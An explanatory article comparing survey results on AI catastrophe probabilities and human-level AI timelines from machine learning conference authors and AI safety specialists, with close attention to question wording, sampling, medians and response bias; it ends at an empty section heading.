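# How AI safety specialists' views differ from those of general machine learning researchers

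## The two groups and the questions put to them

AI safety is work to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, including accidents, misuse and a loss of human control over AI systems. It includes technical research, such as how to make a system pursue the goals its designers intend, and governance work on the laws, standards and company policies that apply to AI. Most researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI, work on other things. Survey organisers have asked both groups how likely an AI catastrophe is and when AI will match human abilities. Safety specialists tend to give higher probabilities of catastrophe.

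In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields polled attendees. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave a median of 10% in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI).

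The two groups were asked different questions. The question at the meeting had a deadline, 2100, and did not name AI as the cause, so a respondent could also count nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The question for the published researchers had no deadline and covered only harm from future advances in AI. The deadline should lower the 25% figure and the wider range of causes should raise it, but the two figures don't show which effect is larger. The polls were also taken fourteen months apart. The fifteen-point gap is therefore a poor measure of how much the two groups disagree, although they may well disagree.

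### Who belongs to each group

Survey organisers find conference authors through publication lists. Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, so the programmes of the main ones serve as a rough register of the field. The research group AI Impacts used this method for ESPAI, a survey it ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the 2022 survey drew on people who had published in the previous year at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences. For 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, and wrote to every author whose contact details they could find, around 20,000 people.

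The main attraction of this rule is that nobody has to judge who is an expert. It gives a doctoral student with one accepted paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory, and it excludes senior researchers whose employers have stopped publishing. This gap has probably grown. Portfolio reports that the ESPAI team thinks its 2024 sample has too few people from the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

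There is no comparable register of safety specialists, the people whose main work is reducing risks from advanced AI. Survey organisers reach them through invitation lists, employers and fellowship programmes. The 2026 figure came from the guest list of one event. Another survey went to about 117 people in 2021. Its organiser wrote directly to the research team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, two university centres and a philanthropic funder passed the survey on to colleagues who studied long-term AI topics.

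Lists like these depend on someone's judgement of who is a specialist, and the mix can change a good deal from one survey to the next. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer in that survey, but 1 of 43 in another survey of specialists from 2020. People who work on present harms such as discrimination often call themselves AI ethicists and seldom appear on such lists.

The groups overlap because safety specialists who publish at conferences such as NeurIPS are also conference authors, and many specialists at OpenAI or DeepMind publish at these venues. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the ESPAI team acknowledges that safety researchers are probably more willing than others to take part, and gives a rough upper limit on their share of respondents. When asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% of respondents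 chose the top answer, "a great deal", which the questionnaire glossed as a particular interest. Almost anyone who works on safety full time would presumably choose that answer, but so would some people who don't, so the true share is likely to be lower. This limit assumes that respondents described themselves accurately. The overlap cannot create the gap between the groups, because if specialists give higher estimates, including them among the conference authors raises that group's average and makes the gap look smaller than it is.

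### What the questions cover

A risk estimate is the probability a respondent gives to human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Survey organisers have worded that catastrophe in several ways and specified different causes and deadlines for it.

| Outcome in the question | Put to | Cause | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Conference authors (ESPAI) | Future AI advances | None |
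| The same | Conference authors (ESPAI) | Human inability to control future advanced AI | None |
| The same | Conference authors (ESPAI) | Future AI advances | 100 years |
| "Extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example | Conference authors (ESPAI) | High-level machine intelligence | None |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Specialists (2026 meeting) | Not stated | 2100 |
| A future drastically less valuable than it could have been | Specialists (2021 survey) | Too little technical safety research | None |
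| The same | Specialists (2021 survey) | AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted | None |

Extinction, the narrowest of these outcomes, means that every human dies. Some forecasting studies include a separate question about it, but ESPAI does not, because its organisers wanted to include futures in which people survive but permanently lose any real power over what happens to them. AI Impacts acknowledges that, as a result, no one can tell how much of a respondent's 10% is for literal extinction and how much is for disempowerment, and that a headline about "extinction risk" may misdescribe what the respondent had in mind. Disempowerment is also open to interpretation. One person at the 2026 meeting noted that a future would not count as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even with no present-day humans left.

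Two of the three ESPAI versions of this question are narrower than the general one. One covers only catastrophes within 100 years, and the other only those caused by loss of control. A consistent person therefore cannot give either a higher probability than the general version. But each respondent sees only one version, chosen at random, so a group's figure for a narrower version can exceed its figure for the general one even if every respondent is consistent. Every respondent also receives the separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes, a looser phrase that includes extinction only as an example.

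Loss of future value is a still broader category, and it comes from philosophy. Nick Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe both the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. By this definition, a comfortable civilisation that falls far short of its potential could qualify even if nobody died. People differ on how far short it must fall. The organiser of the 2021 survey later wrote that he would count the loss of a tenth of the future's value, whereas some of his readers had taken "drastically" to mean a loss of well over half. A specialist answering this question and a conference author answering one about extinction may therefore give the same percentage for quite different events.

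Questions about dates have the same difficulty. ESPAI has two definitions of human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when the same is true of every occupation. Grace and colleagues point out that, since an occupation consists largely of tasks, a world with HLMI should already have FAOL or be close to it. Both definitions concern what machines could do, and respondents are instructed to think of "feasibility, not adoption". However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the ESPAI wording rules out.

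Specialists are more often asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no settled meaning. At the 2026 meeting, it meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. This is easier than automating every task or every occupation, so a respondent with consistent views should give it an earlier date.

The arithmetic behind the dates differs too. Grace and colleagues collect three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent and fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to the three. If F_i(t) is respondent i's probability that the milestone arrives by year t, the group's curve is the average of the individual ones:

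F(t) = (F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)) / n

Newspapers quote the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5. That year depends on both where each person centres their forecast and how widely they spread their uncertainty. The organisers of the 2026 meeting simply asked each person for the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving and took the median of the replies.

### Medians, means and missing answers

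Suppose ten people estimate the chance of a catastrophe and answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 22, 40 and 70%. The median is the middle of the ordered list, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, which is 5%. The mean is the sum divided by ten, which is 16%. If the most worried person had answered 95% instead of 70%, the mean would have risen to 18.5% and the median would not have changed. Without the two highest answers, the mean would fall to about 6% and the median would still be 5%.

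Answers about AI risk are often lopsided, because nobody can answer below zero and a minority give very high numbers. The median shows where the middle respondent stands but doesn't show how worried that minority is. The mean includes the minority's answers but depends heavily on a few people. Comparing one group's mean with another group's median can produce a gap where none exists.

AI Impacts reports a 15% response rate for ESPAI in 2023. In 2024 the team invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%. It kept 1,580 of those responses after removing the ones from people it had invited by mistake. Low rates are normal for very large mailings. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was about 10%. The 2021 survey of specialists had a higher rate of 38%, with 44 replies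 from about 117 people.

A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who answer differ from those who do not. This is called non-response bias. For example, if 100 of 1,000 researchers would put the risk at 30% and the other 900 would put it at 5%, the true mean is 7.5%. If 40 of the more worried researchers and 90 of the others reply, the response rate is 13% and the mean of the replies is nearly 13%. The median is still the correct 5%, and would change only if at least 90 of the 100 more worried researchers replied.

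Knowing a survey's topic in advance can cause this kind of imbalance. ESPAI's 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", while the 2021 survey of specialists was titled "Existential risk from AI". A good response rate also gives no information about people who were never invited, which is the larger worry with a hand-picked list.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded or laid out. ESPAI's organisers look for such effects by giving different versions of a question to random subsets of respondents. For questions about dates, half of the respondents are given probabilities and supply the years, and the other half are given years and supply the probabilities. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference between the halves that is too large to be chance must come from the wording. Critics also object to the choice of subject. Scientific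 American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the extinction question frames the issue, and reports the complaint that speculative scenarios draw attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Comparing versions of the extinction question cannot settle that objection, since all of them mention extinction.

### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

Specialists may give higher risk estimates because the surveys differ in wording and sampling, because worried people choose to work on safety, or because specialists know something that other researchers do not. More than one of these can contribute to the gap.

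If wording and sampling are responsible for the gap, it should shrink or disappear when the same organisers ask both groups the same question at the same time and recruit them in similar ways. Rewording a question within a single group should also shift answers by about as much as the gap. Comparisons across separate surveys cannot test this, because too much varies at once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for example, adapted an ESPAI question for the audience of an event at Harvard University and listed five possible reasons why its figures differed from ESPAI's: a self-selected audience, a different population, an extra word in the question ("unimpeded"), ranges to tick instead of a blank to fill in, and more than two years of progress in AI between the surveys. The data could not separate the effects of these differences.

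Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions produce much of the apparent disagreement about AGI, but not all of it. They say that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different views on timelines and risk. But this is a judgement about experts in general, not a measurement of the gap between specialists and conference authors.

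Self-selection means that people choose a job because of views they already hold. If it produces the gap, future specialists should already give high estimates as students or job applicants, and years of safety work should raise those estimates only slightly. People who find the danger far-fetched also have little reason to enter the field, and may prefer to build more capable systems. Neither kind of self-selection shows who is right. Someone who changed career after studying the arguments with an open mind and finding them convincing is self-selected too, and may have had good reasons for the move.

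If expertise causes the difference, conference authors should move towards the specialists' estimates after studying the same arguments and evidence, even if they had no prior wish to study them. Specialists should also have the better record on AI forecasts whose dates have passed. Surveys can at least measure who knows the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with particular safety concepts, which objections they held and how they reacted to arguments for concern. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's risk estimate.) A link between familiarity and worry in such data would fit expertise and self-selection equally well, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to randomly assign who receives the arguments, or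 question the same people before and after they learn them.

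## What conference authors say about risk and timelines

The most recent ESPAI answers date from December 2024, and AI Impacts published them in September 2026. Portfolio reports that the 1,580 researchers in the analysis gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. Their median probability that future AI advances will cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, and their mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The four survey rounds support "sooner", since the expected date has moved earlier each time, but they give much weaker evidence that conference authors have become more worried.

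### From individual answers to a group forecast

AI Impacts pays people to take part in its surveys. It tests its questions by having trial respondents say aloud what they think each one means, and it has kept the wording almost unchanged so that rounds can be compared. The first round was small. In *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, the project's leader, Grace (2017), counted 355 respondents and nearly four times as many people who did not answer. AI Impacts now puts the number of respondents at 352.

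Each respondent sees a randomly chosen part of the questionnaire. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, according to AI Impacts. The people who see a question nearly always answer it (96% on average in 2023). A figure from "2,778 researchers" may therefore come from a few hundred, but they are a random sample of everyone who took part. The extinction question goes to more respondents than most, and 1,489 people answered one of its three versions in 2024.

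The team calculates the group's date by averaging the respondents' probability curves, and the result can be far from a typical respondent's own date. Suppose one researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2040 and an 80% chance by 2045. A second is very unsure and gives it a 20% chance by 2045 and a 50% chance by 2100. Their average for 2045 is 50%, so the group's date is 2045, but the midpoint of their own 50% dates is 2070. People who expect HLMI late but are very unsure can therefore make the group's date earlier. The organisers of the 2026 safety meeting used the median of personal dates, which is not affected by how widely each person spreads their uncertainty.

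Individual forecasts span a wide range. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round, the median answers on full automation of labor were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. The typical respondent's 10% and 90% estimates were thus about 150 years apart.

### Dates for human-level AI

| Answers given | Venues | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years ahead |
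|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The 2022 row has two dates because the organisers have given two. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives 2059, but Grace and colleagues later described the 2023 result, 2047, as 13 years earlier than the 2022 one, which implies 2060. This difference is small compared with the shift of at least twelve years between 2022 and 2023. The date had moved by only a year or two in the six years before that.

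Some of that jump could come from the four venues that AI Impacts added in 2023, since their authors may have had different views all along. The added venues can't explain the further fall of five years in 2024, because the same six venues were used. But each round has a new set of recent authors, so even this fall doesn't show that individual researchers changed their minds.

In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a new group of machine learning researchers for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) and recontacted some who had answered ESPAI in 2016. The recontacted group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. The new group gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, defined as machines being able to do all or almost all the tasks that people can do. That is a slightly easier target than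 HLMI, which requires every task, but the date was almost the same as ESPAI's in 2016 and 2022. Conference authors as a group seem to have held a fairly stable view until 2022 and then revised it sharply.

All the HLMI dates assume that scientific work continues without major disruption. Respondents who expect a war or a long legal ban on AI development are supposed to set that expectation aside. The dates therefore reflect how hard respondents think the problem is, and a researcher's forecast without this assumption could be later.

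The bigger difficulty is that the same people give far later dates when asked about occupations. The date for a 50% chance of full automation of labor was 2164 in the 2022 round, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The gap between this date and the one for human-level AI has shrunk from about a century to 56 years, but by the definitions it should be close to zero. Portfolio reports that the ESPAI team does not know why the gap is so large and thinks that the differing definitions and question formats may contribute. In its 2022 post, AI Impacts acknowledged that its headline date was biased because it left out the answers on full automation. The 2024 headline date of 2042 has the same bias. A reader who saw only the occupations question would conclude that conference authors expect human-level AI at the end of the century.

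Conference authors don't rule out early arrival of HLMI. In the 2023 survey, their group forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation of labor by 2037. They also gave at least a 50% chance to several narrower milestones by 2028, including an AI system that builds a payment processing site from scratch and one that downloads and fine-tunes a language model without help.

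In 2016, AI Impacts also asked what would happen after HLMI arrived. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. The survey also covered the "intelligence explosion" argument, which holds that AI systems able to do AI research would improve themselves very quickly. Half of respondents put the chance that this argument is broadly correct at 40% or less, and 29% put it above 60%. Many arguments for catastrophic risk rely on a rapid transition of this kind, so the answers, though now ten years old, suggest that a good part of the field had doubts about one of their main steps.

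### Has the risk estimate doubled?

Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the general extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

A median can jump in this way because people asked for a probability tend to choose round numbers. Answers cluster at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%, so a median that rises above 5% usually moves straight to 10%. Suppose 52 of 100 respondents answer 5% or less, the other 48 answer 10% or more, and the median is 5%. If three people switch from 5% to 10%, 51 respondents are then at 10% or more, and the median doubles to 10%, while the mean rises by only 0.15 percentage points.

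The ESPAI results fit this explanation. In the 2022 round, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, and the median for that question was 5%. In 2024, with the three versions of the extinction question pooled, 51% gave at least 10%. The questions differ, but in both cases the share was close to half, the point at which the median reaches 10%. When AI Impacts checked whether dropouts could have distorted the 2023 results, it found that the 45th percentile was 5%, the same as the median, which is a further hint that answers clustered at 5%. One of the three versions, about losing control of AI, already had a median of 10% in 2023.

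Bunching cannot explain the whole increase, because it does not raise the mean by much. Switches from 5% to 10% would raise the mean by 2.1 points only if 42% of respondents made them. In that case, far more than 51% would have answered 10% or above, unless nearly everyone else had been below 10% to begin with. Some of the increase must come from higher answers or from chance. If 1,300 people answered the general version in 2023 and 750 in 2024, and answers in both years had a standard deviation of 20 points, random variation alone would produce differences of up to 1.8 points in either direction 95% of the time. A rise of 2.1 points is barely outside that range, and a slightly larger standard deviation would bring it inside. The two rounds are therefore compatible with a small increase in concern but give little support for a doubling.

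The median probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved fourteen years earlier. This is surprising if researchers think that earlier HLMI leaves less time to make AI safe. Perhaps they don't think so, or perhaps their views changed gradually but the median stayed at 5% because people tend to answer in round numbers. Zhang and colleagues found 2% in 2019 on a similar question, but AI Impacts notes that the wording was not identical, so this does not show that concern dipped and then recovered.

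These numbers are also judgements about something that has never happened. According to Portfolio, the ESPAI team cautions that even expert opinion may be inaccurate about such events.

### The spread of opinion

Conference authors differ among themselves at least as much as they differ, as a group, from the specialists. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while almost half put it at 10% or more. In 2023, the share giving at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% across four questions on extinction or similar outcomes. In 2024, 26% of respondents gave at least 25% on the pooled extinction questions. The median among the 59 people at the 2026 safety meeting was also 25%, although the wording and deadline were different.

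The 26% of respondents who gave a probability of 25% or more have a large effect on the mean. If those below 10% averaged 3%, and those from 10% up to 25% averaged 15%, this group must have averaged about 50% to produce the pooled mean of 18.2%, and would account for about 13 of the 18 points. The mean is therefore a poor description of any particular researcher, because half gave less than 10% and a sizeable minority put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 50%.

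Many researchers who expect a good outcome still see some chance of a terrible one. In addition to answering the extinction question, ESPAI respondents divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad (something like extinction). The median answers in 2016 were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. (These add up to 80% because each median was calculated separately.) In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of respondents gave more probability to good outcomes than to bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good outcome. AI Impacts concludes that confident optimists and confident pessimists are both rare.

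The share of optimists depends heavily on what counts as optimism. A net optimist in ESPAI may have put most of the probability on a neutral result. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports that only 33% of the practitioners it covers view AI's long-term impact favourably, and compares this with Pew's result. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so the lower figure is not evidence of a decline. In both, the public was less favourable than the professionals, at 17% in Pew's and 10% in the other.

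Researchers have also expressed caution in surveys that do not ask for a probability. In 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Of the 480 respondents, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That is a substantial minority, but the figure can't be converted into a risk estimate, because one researcher might call a 2% chance plausible and another might reserve the word for 20%. The threshold also differs from ESPAI's, since a nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity without ending it or permanently removing its power.

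More conference authors are highly concerned about misinformation, misuse of AI and inequality than about a powerful AI system with badly set goals. ESPAI respondents also rate how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2024, 83% thought that AI making false information such as deepfakes easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% had this level of concern about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and growing inequality. For a powerful AI system with badly set goals, the share was 46%.

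The ranking is starker when researchers have to name their main concern. Portfolio describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk in answer to an open question. This is compatible with ESPAI's numbers, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still think that misinformation, which is already here, is more pressing. The result is weakened by the survey's response rate, which AI Impacts puts at 4%, well below ESPAI's. Still, it suggests that a median of 10% does not mean the typical conference author worries much about extinction.

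### How old the answers are

The answers were 21 months old by the time AI Impacts published the 2024 results. No ESPAI respondent had seen the models released in 2025 and 2026 or the incidents involving them, which may explain part of the gap with the 2026 safety meeting. A new ESPAI round might well give an earlier date for HLMI, as every previous round has. Its risk estimates are harder to predict, because in past rounds they did not consistently rise as the dates moved earlier.

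Even recent forecasts go out of date quickly. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a panel of experts how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a starting value of 1.5 hours on April 20 and a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the research organisation METR added a new model, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, to the benchmark. The panel is not a sample of conference authors, but this shows how much can change in three weeks, let alone 21 months.

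In a small, more recent poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people online between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to work on AI, including preprints. The results appear in a Romanian press report, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It reports that 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. AGI here meant a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much less demanding than HLMI. In the same poll, 52.4% said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

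Of the respondents, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major danger to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and only 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, while 9.7% expected it to be extremely negative. With 103 respondents, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if the sample is random, and the entry criteria were looser than ESPAI's, which were based on six venues. The poll cannot show whether conference authors' views have changed since December 2024, but it found much the same mix of general optimism and serious concern as ESPAI did in 2023.

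## What safety specialists say about risk and timelines

In three surveys of safety specialists since 2020, median risk estimates ranged from 10% to 30%. Differences in the questions explain some of that range, but specialists who answer the same question also disagree. In 2021, one respondent put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 2% and another at 96%. Specialists agree more on dates. In February 2026, the middle half of respondents at a meeting of safety leaders gave years between 2031 and 2036 for a 50% chance of AGI.

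### The 2020 and 2021 surveys

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran the 2021 survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 responded that May. They estimated the probability that each of two causes would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median estimate was 20% for too little technical safety research and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The means were about 30% and about 40%, respectively.

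To answer the first question, respondents had to imagine a world with enough safety research. Bensinger suggested one in which ten thousand well-coordinated researchers worked on the problem for the equivalent of 200 years before AGI arrived. Anyone who thought developers would ignore the results, or that the problem had no solution, therefore had reason to give a lower answer to the first question than to the second. One person answered 20% to the first and 90% to the second because they thought safety research was necessary but far from sufficient.

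Some respondents explained how much their answers depended on the wording of the questions, even with their views about AI unchanged. One who had answered 50% to the second question thought 15% would fit a narrower reading better. Another would have lowered their answer from 56% to 38% on a literal reading, because the people deploying an AI system may want something harmful.

Even people who knew the field well were poor at guessing the results. In *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a discussion held before the results came out, one reader expected a median of 6% and a mean of 14% on the first question, far below the actual figures. Bensinger had guessed too high. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a similar claim more than a 10% chance. In his survey, 11 of the 19 researchers from those organisations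 (58%) did so.

An earlier survey of much the same field found lower estimates. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021) reports answers from August 2020 by 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers invited (56%). The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%.

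This survey defined a catastrophe very broadly. It started from Bostrom's definition and counted a catastrophe as "due to AI" if people could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One commenter pointed out that this would include a nuclear war in 2050 that people could have prevented by building a well-designed AGI in time. Carlier and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have made that clear to respondents.

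The 2020 question covered misuse and war as well as misbehaving AI systems, so a group with consistent views should have given it a higher answer than Bensinger's second question. Instead, the median was 10% for the 2020 question and 30% for Bensinger's. Differences between the surveys may explain this. The 2020 organisers did not invite OpenAI or DeepMind staff but included several smaller institutes. Bensinger's respondents may have known that he thought the risk was high. Bensinger also let people type any number, whereas the 2020 respondents picked from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%.

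MIRI's larger share of Bensinger's sample is the easiest of these causes to check. Leaving out the five people who said they worked there lowers the mean on his second question from 40% to about 35%, so they account for less than a third of the 17-point difference between the two means. Some who left the employer field blank may also have worked at MIRI. The published results don't show how much each of the other causes contributed.

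The two medians are twenty points apart, although the surveys were only nine months apart and contacted four of the same organisations. That is more than the fifteen-point gap between the 2026 meeting and the conference authors. A single survey of specialists is therefore weak evidence of what specialists in general believe.

### Employers, types of work and kinds of catastrophe

On Bensinger's second question, MIRI respondents gave a median of 70% and a mean of 80%, while OpenAI respondents gave a median of 26% and a mean of 21%. All respondents who named an employer other than MIRI had a median of 26% and a mean of 28%. MIRI is clearly an outlier, but its figures come from five people, a small sample for describing an organisation, let alone a school of thought.

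There is even less data on types of work. Of the 19 researchers from the five organisations in Bensinger's prediction, 15 did technical safety research and four worked on strategy. Ten of the technical researchers gave more than 10% on the first question, compared with one of the strategy researchers. This could mean that technical researchers worry more about a shortage of technical research, or it could be chance.

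Specialists also have different catastrophes in mind. Carlier and colleagues asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to divide 100% among six possible explanations:

- a single hostile AI system that quickly becomes able to take over the world;
- several AI systems that developers accidentally train to seek influence;
- AI systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about;
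- a war made worse by AI;
- deliberate misuse of AI;
- something else.

The median for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "something else" was 20%. Respondents disagreed a lot despite these similar medians. At least one respondent gave 70% or more to each scenario, and 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. On average, estimates were 9 to 18 percentage points from the mean, depending on the scenario. If respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different explanation, that average would have been about 28 points.

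They weren't confident in these answers either. On a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die), the median respondent's confidence was 2. Since entering the field, 69% had become less inclined to expect the first scenario, possibly because they now thought something else would go wrong first. The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the first three scenarios, in which AI systems themselves have the wrong goals. Two specialists who both put the overall risk at 10% may therefore be worried about different things, and one may be thinking mainly of what people will do with AI.

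### Later surveys and the dates specialists expect

Organisers have since tried other ways of reaching specialists. In late 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities invited 229 people to take its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, and 107 replied. The survey covered risk and timelines, as well as views on funding 53 possible policy and research goals. Rethink Priorities chose people it thought knowledgeable about "longtermist AI governance". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, so the list leaned towards people with that moral outlook as well as the relevant expertise.

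Conjecture (2023), an AI safety company, surveyed its own staff in April 2023 and received 23 responses. One question used the ESPAI wording about "human inability to control future advanced A.I. systems", which removes most of the wording problem when comparing the two surveys. But all 23 respondents had chosen to work for the same employer, and the MIRI answers show that views can differ greatly between employers.

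A larger survey in spring 2024 included no questions about probabilities. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, describe the views of about 125 researchers in alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. They recruited nearly all of them with a post on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers interested in AI risk. Their company, AE Studio, offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. According to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, only researchers with current grant funding were eligible, and the donations it lists imply that 93 people qualified. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more.

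These researchers rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. Most did not expect AGI within five years (by 2029), but they wrongly thought that most of their colleagues did. They generally doubted that alignment research was on track to succeed before AGI. AE Studio also found that they were more hopeful about making significant progress by then than they thought their colleagues were. If researchers in the field overestimate their colleagues' alarm, outsiders who judge the field by its most prominent voices probably do too.

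The most recent figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risks. The organisers published the answers of 59 attendees as *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. The survey asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

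This probability includes outcomes other than an AI system wiping people out. One respondent put extinction below 10% and was more concerned about permanent disempowerment. Another thought most of the danger came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. When the organisers asked which problems deserved more resources, 43 of the 59 respondents chose "more" or "much more" for scenarios in which people use AI to seize power. On average, respondents slightly favoured fewer resources for takeovers by AI systems with the wrong goals, almost entirely because of those who expected AGI later.

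Attendees' dates for a 50% chance of AGI ranged from 2027 to 2045, with a median of 2033. Only 22% gave AGI at least an even chance by 2030, while 73% did by 2035. The 2030 figure fits the 2024 finding that most alignment researchers did not expect AGI by 2029. Several people said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had excluded physical jobs, and one of them estimated the difference at one to three years.

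People who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about whether humanity will keep control of it. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

In the discussion below the results, one critic objected that the guests came largely from one cluster of opinion, which the critic thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking on AI safety, and that the organisers had recommended reading that favoured certain priorities. One of the organisers accepted the first point but doubted that the reading had much effect, as many attendees had probably answered before they saw it. Another commenter named five groups outside the cluster, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought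 about half of the five were decently represented. More guests from MIRI would probably raise the median and more academics would probably lower it, so the overall effect is unclear. The organisers also left out anyone who did not agree to publication, which they acknowledge as a further source of bias.

Individual statements are an even worse guide to specialists' views. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade was above 10%. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company, wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* quotes both men. We can't infer the average Anthropic researcher's view from either statement, because alarmed people have more reason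 to speak out and are more likely to attract a reporter's attention. Retelling can also distort a forecast. The newspaper's summary changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

### The 2026 Delphi study

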